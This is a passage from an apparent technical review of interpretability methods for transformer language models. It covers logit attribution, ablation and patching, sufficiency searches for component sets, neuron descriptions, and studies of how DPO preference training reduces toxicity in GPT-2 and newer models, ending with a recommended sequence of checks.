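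The algebra also doesn't determine which contributions cancel each other. In the example, one can pair the small positive contributions with small negative ones and credit the three large components with most of the result. One can also pair the three large contributions with 90 of the negative ones, which leaves a net of 10 from 200 small positive contributions and 100 negative ones. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing which components respond to which. If a later head erases what an earlier one wrote, the count will include the earlier head and leave out the later one, although nothing of the earlier head's contribution remains.

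Oskin thinks the cancelling contributions are mostly upkeep, such as carrying information from layer to layer. As evidence, Oskin fitted a fixed linear map from each layer's input to its output. The map accounted for 74% of what a typical layer adds when measured by length, or about 55% by squared length. This part of the computation also matters to the prediction, since the model still produced the same token about a quarter of the time when Oskin replaced the components at a position with the maps alone.

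Oskin also tested whether the remaining components prepare information for later tokens. Oskin kept either the components behind the prediction or an equal number of random ones, and removed everything else at that position. Predictions of later tokens got worse by about the same amount in both cases, and Oskin concludes that the rest of the model isn't mainly storing information for later. However, both conditions remove nearly all of the same components, so the result would look the same if those components did serve later tokens.

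The 53 components account for the predicted token's lead over the average token, but its lead over the runner-up is much smaller. In six models, Oskin looked at positions where two tokens were both plausible and found that the losing token had 63–84% of the winner's net contribution. A different set of components may therefore account for the lead over the runner-up.

### What a prediction can't lose, and what can produce it

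Oskin also removed the largest contributors at the position of the prediction, increasing the number removed until the predicted token changed. The median number needed was 13 components, excluding predictions that didn't change however many top contributors were removed. Removing similar numbers of random components changed at most 5% of predictions.

After a removal, the token's logit fell by only 42–50% of the amount the sum predicts. Oskin attributes the difference to self-repair, and rescaling by the final normalisation may account for part of it. On the original GPT-2, in up to 45% of cases, a removal raised the token's raw logit but lowered its margin over the strongest competitor, or the reverse, so Oskin recommends using the margin.

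A prediction may depend on 13 components that aren't enough to produce it on their own. To test this, Oskin kept a small set of components at one position, set all others there to zero and let the kept components recompute their outputs. A search added the components that these needed as inputs until the original token was again the model's top prediction, then removed every unnecessary component. Of 150 predictions, Oskin excluded the 18 that the model could make from the token's embedding alone. The search found a sufficient set for 115 of the other 132, with a median of 8 components.

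Keeping eight random components never reproduced the token, and keeping the eight with the largest contributions did so only 7% of the time. In the original GPT-2, keeping all the components that make up 90% of the net reproduced the token for half of the predictions. A contribution describes what a component writes in the intact model, and the component may write something else when its inputs are removed.

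One of Oskin's examples shows that an unreadable component can matter more to a prediction than a readable one. After "When everything is going well then you just", the baseline predicts "have". A neuron in the last layer has "have", "has" and "had" at the top of its list. But the only component whose removal changes the prediction is an attention channel in layer 1, which acts through a neuron in layer 10 that feeds the readable one. The channel's top tokens are "cy", "sh" and "interpreter", and "have" isn't among its first 999.

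The number 8 needs several qualifications. The search uses the known answer at every step, so it can't show in advance which components will matter. The model still runs normally at all other positions, and the remaining attention channels can use information from them. The token only has to rank first, with most of its competition removed, and its probability can differ from the original. The sets also aren't unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, a fifth of the resulting sets shared no components with the original ones.

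Still, a set's output depends on the text. When Oskin kept a set in a different context, it produced the original token only 7% of the time. Across the twelve outside models, the median size of a sufficient set ranged from 2 to 16 components. The two models with 7 billion parameters had sets among the smallest, but the search succeeded on only 79 of their 120 predictions.

### Naming what components write and read

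Oskin described components by the predictions they help to make. For each of 1.5 million predictions, Oskin recorded the 20 components that contributed most. If a component appeared in at least 20 of these lists, the tokens it had helped to predict became its description. A description counted as coherent if its tokens were used more similarly in the training text than random tokens of the same frequency. Of the baseline's components, 47.7% had a coherent description.

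Most of the descriptions were of grammatical categories, such as first names, negated auxiliary verbs or units of measurement. Only 1–2% of neurons in the first layers appeared often enough to receive a description, compared with 95% in the last layer. To check whether the descriptions matched the components' effects, Oskin deleted components and measured the drop in the token's logit. Deleting a component credited with less than 5% of a token's total lowered the logit by about a third of a unit, while deleting one credited with more than 15% lowered it by more than two units. The overall correlation between a component's credited share and the drop in the logit was 0.60.

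Even when components are well described, usually no single one determines the prediction. Oskin compared each component's output with the direction that would favour the predicted token. A typical component had a cosine of 0.07 with this direction and the strongest had 0.156, but the sum of all the outputs reached 0.45. So each component promotes a range of suitable words, and the predicted word stands out only when the outputs are added together. Lists such as "has, have, was" and "make, raise, ask" show what kinds of words the components favour, but the lists alone don't show which word the model will predict.

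To find out which tokens activate a neuron, Oskin replaced the output matrix with a separate token table for each layer:

E(l, t) = average vector entering the MLP of layer l when token t stands at a fixed position

Each row of the table is an average for one token over different contexts. The dot product of a neuron's key with a row predicts how strongly that token will activate the neuron. Oskin tested this by inserting 512 common tokens into other contexts and measuring the activations. On average, 58.9% of the table's eight highest-scoring tokens for a neuron were among its eight strongest activators. Projecting the key through the output matrix gave 7%, and chance was 1.6%. The table needs no training, but like a fitted lens it depends on a sample of text.

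The method works only for the top of the list. When Oskin asked for half of the 512 tokens, agreement fell below chance. This is because the activation function, GELU, has its lowest value at an input of about −0.75 and rises back towards zero as the input falls further. A token for which the key produces a strongly negative input can therefore give a higher activation than one for which the input is mildly negative. Attention channels have no such function between the input and the value they copy, and their agreement stayed between 84% and 90% however many tokens Oskin asked for.

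### Broken models can look more readable

Oskin trained the baseline eight times with different random starting points, and three of the runs failed. The failed models had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) between 21.6 and 39.5, compared with 19.0–19.7 for the others. The failed models were easier to read by a variant of the token-table test. Their keys matched the activating tokens 41–49% of the time, against 34–38% for the successful models. In the worst model, a single component supplied 90% of the net, and removing it changed the prediction.

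These models had lost much of the variety in their internal vectors, which leaves less to describe. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a similar failure in single neurons. A training penalty of v(1 − v) pushed each neuron's output v towards 0 or 1. The penalty is zero for a neuron that switches between 0 and 1, but also for one that always outputs 1 and so carries no information. Training drove neurons towards constant outputs until a further penalty required them to vary. A small circuit or a tidy word list is therefore a good sign only if the model also performs well.

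### Credit goes to the last writer

Oskin's accounting covers ordinary text, while Gao and Gao applied the same kind of sum to a single task and also traced where the information came from. Each prompt in that task listed sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and ended with a new sentence for the model to label.

On average, the separate terms added up to within 0.05 of the model's margin between the correct label and the other one. That error isn't negligible, because Qwen3-4B's average margin with twelve examples was only 0.68.

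When the sentence to be labelled belonged to the other class, Qwen's margin moved by −1.33. Fourteen of the model's 1,152 heads accounted for half of this change, and 46 accounted for 80%. In SmolLM3-3B, the numbers were 8 and 45 out of 576. Direct contributions of whole groups of layers show where the change entered the logits:

| Part of Qwen3-4B | Direct contribution to the change |
|---|---|
| Attention in layers 30–35 | −1.12 |
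| Attention in layers 21–29 | −0.36 |
| Late MLP layers | +0.25 |
| Everything else | −0.10 |

The table attributes the decision to the last six layers, but patching showed that it also depends heavily on attention in layers 21–29. When Gao and Gao copied the outputs of attention in layers 21–29 from one version of the prompt into the other, the margin moved by −1.10, over 80% of the full change. Heads in these layers find the examples of the matching class and fetch their labels. Later components read the result and write it to the logits, so the sum attributes the decision to those components.

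To trace the route, Gao and Gao copied the outputs of twenty of the label-fetching heads while holding later layers' inputs at their original values. About a quarter of the heads' effect passed through attention in the last six layers, about 40% passed through the MLPs there, and the rest went straight to the logits. Earlier still, about twenty other heads attach each example's class to its label. They do this at the label's position, so what they write there is not a term in the sum at the last position.

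The experiments also show why it is risky to dismiss opposing contributions as upkeep. Another 24 heads push against the label that the model has seen most recently. Removing them nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39, while removing random heads raised it by 0.22. But without them, the model favoured whichever label came last, so these heads correct a bias.

The results of Gao and Gao's sufficiency tests depended heavily on what replaced the missing heads' outputs. When they used averages from ordinary text, the 67 heads they had identified did no better than random heads. With outputs from similar prompts, an expanded set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin. With 189 heads, the reduced model had a larger margin than the full one, because many of the heads left out lowered the margin. So a set of components can pass a sufficiency test without behaving like the model it came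 from.

The sum was also a poor predictor of an ablation's effect. No head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2 to the margin, so Gao and Gao expected removing the seven largest contributors in the last six layers to lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5. It fell by 0.16, with an uncertainty range that included no change.

### Ranking parts one at a time

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding an equation that fits a set of data points. An encoder reads the data and a decoder writes the equation one symbol at a time, from a vocabulary of about 20 tokens. They looked for the encoder components that the model needs to write a given symbol, such as "sin".

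They conclude that direct logit attribution is of limited use for finding circuits. However, the method they call by that name is patching. They replace one component's output with an average and measure the change in the logit, which includes the responses of later components. The encoder also doesn't write to the stream that the decoder turns into logits, since the decoder has to read the encoder's output first. The experiment therefore tests whether one can build an explanation by ranking parts by their individual effects, but it doesn't test the residual sum.

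For "sin", the readable parts did not add up to an explanation of the prediction. van Breda and Acar replaced all the components with averages, then restored them one by one, starting with the component that had the largest individual effect. Restoring the first 50 didn't improve performance at all, and the model worked properly only after almost all the components were restored. One would expect this if many components are useful only together, like the AND gates described earlier. Oskin's result for the eight largest contributors has the same explanation.

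Searching for whole sets of components worked better. An evolutionary algorithm tried many combinations, favouring small sets that preserved the model's performance. With only the 57 components it found for "sin", the model always ranked the right symbol among its top three choices. When the researchers disabled those 57 and kept the rest, the right symbol was never in the top three.

Across all symbols and test variants, the circuits contained 40–78% of the components searched. Only 13 of 28 circuits met all three of the researchers' criteria: the circuit works on its own, the model fails without it, and no part of it is unnecessary. The researchers suggest that a vocabulary of 20 tokens forces computation to be spread across many components, so the low success rate may not carry over to language models. As in Gao and Gao's experiments, a reduced model could outperform the full one. One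 circuit for the logarithm ranked the correct symbol first 66% of the time, compared with 31% for the whole model.

### Toxic words and preference training

These problems matter when developers want to know what safety training has changed. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes GPT-2 medium write less toxic text. DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

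They first looked for components that promote toxic words in the original model. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer vectors, then picked the 128 MLP write vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Several of these vectors showed clear themes when projected into vocabulary space. Some promoted swear words, and others promoted insults such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

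To test the vectors, Lee and colleagues subtracted them from the last layer's output while the model completed 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Subtracting one layer-19 write vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. This result confirms that the vector's direction promotes toxic text. It is weaker evidence about the neuron, because they subtracted a fixed amount of the vector whether or not the neuron was active.

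DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic write vectors, which had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their original versions. The corresponding neurons had become less active. Lee and colleagues found that small changes across earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the directions that activate these neurons. They concluded that the model had learned to bypass its toxic vectors.

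To show that the ability was still there, they multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10 in the trained model. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, as high as before training. So these neurons can bring the toxicity back, but this does not show that the training removed it by making them less active.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this with activation patching in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* In the original model, they set the toxic neurons' activations to their average values after DPO and did not change the other neurons' weights. If the bypass explained the training's effect, this should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did. They tried this on neurons with a toxic word among their ten closest tokens, and on the 256 neurons whose write vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe.

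| Model | Neurons with toxic top tokens | Share of DPO's effect | Share for the 256 most similar neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 1.96% | 3.14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.41% | 2.47% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.63% | 16.5% |

The neurons with readable toxic lists therefore account for at most a fifth of the effect, and almost none of it in the newer models. Yang and colleagues found that DPO had slightly shifted the activations of neurons throughout the model. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity, and the rest pushed more. Many small shifts can add up to more than a few large ones. If 59 neurons each push 0.1 less and 50,000 others each push 0.001 less, the total reduction is 5.9 from the 59 and 50 from the others.

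Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that pushed less towards toxicity into four groups, by whether their write vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma. This is good evidence that the effect is distributed, but it is less informative about the groups themselves, because together they contain every neuron that moved in the right direction. The patched model also has an advantage over DPO because it leaves out the neurons that moved the other way.

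A better test of their account used no information from the trained model. They took a direction that represents toxicity, then changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced the neuron's contribution to it. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the outputs matched reference text somewhat less well. The method still worked fairly well when they built the direction from token embeddings alone, by subtracting the average embedding of five words such as "hello" and "peace" from that of five swear words. The vocabulary therefore gave them a usable direction, even though most of the neurons that moved the model along it had no toxic words at the top of their lists.

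### An order for the checks

These studies support a sequence that starts with cheap calculations and ends with experiments that can overturn them.

1. Compute the whole sum and compare it with the model's output. The report should name the tokens compared, the unit (head, channel or neuron) and the total used for any percentages. Counting whole heads instead of channels would have reduced Oskin's 53 components to 24.
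2. Project what the largest contributors write, using the sign of their activations. When Oskin amplified components in two gated models, the effect matched the word list in 52–57% of cases if the list ignored the sign, and in 96–97% if it took the sign into account.
3. Vary the prompt in ways that should and shouldn't matter. In Gao and Gao's task, replacing an example's sentence with one of the other class moved the margin by −2.87. Another sentence of the same class and length moved it by only 0.08.
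4. Ablate the components together, compare the change in the margin with the change predicted by the sum, and repeat the test with random components from the same layers.
5. Patch activations between prompts to find earlier components that supplied the information. To explain the effect of training, patch between the versions of the model before and after it, as Yang and colleagues did.
6. Keep only the proposed components and see whether the prediction survives. The replacement for everything else should come from similar prompts, or the researcher should show that the result doesn't depend on it. The reduced model should also reproduce the full model's margin and its mistakes, since one that does better has lost components that the explanation needs.
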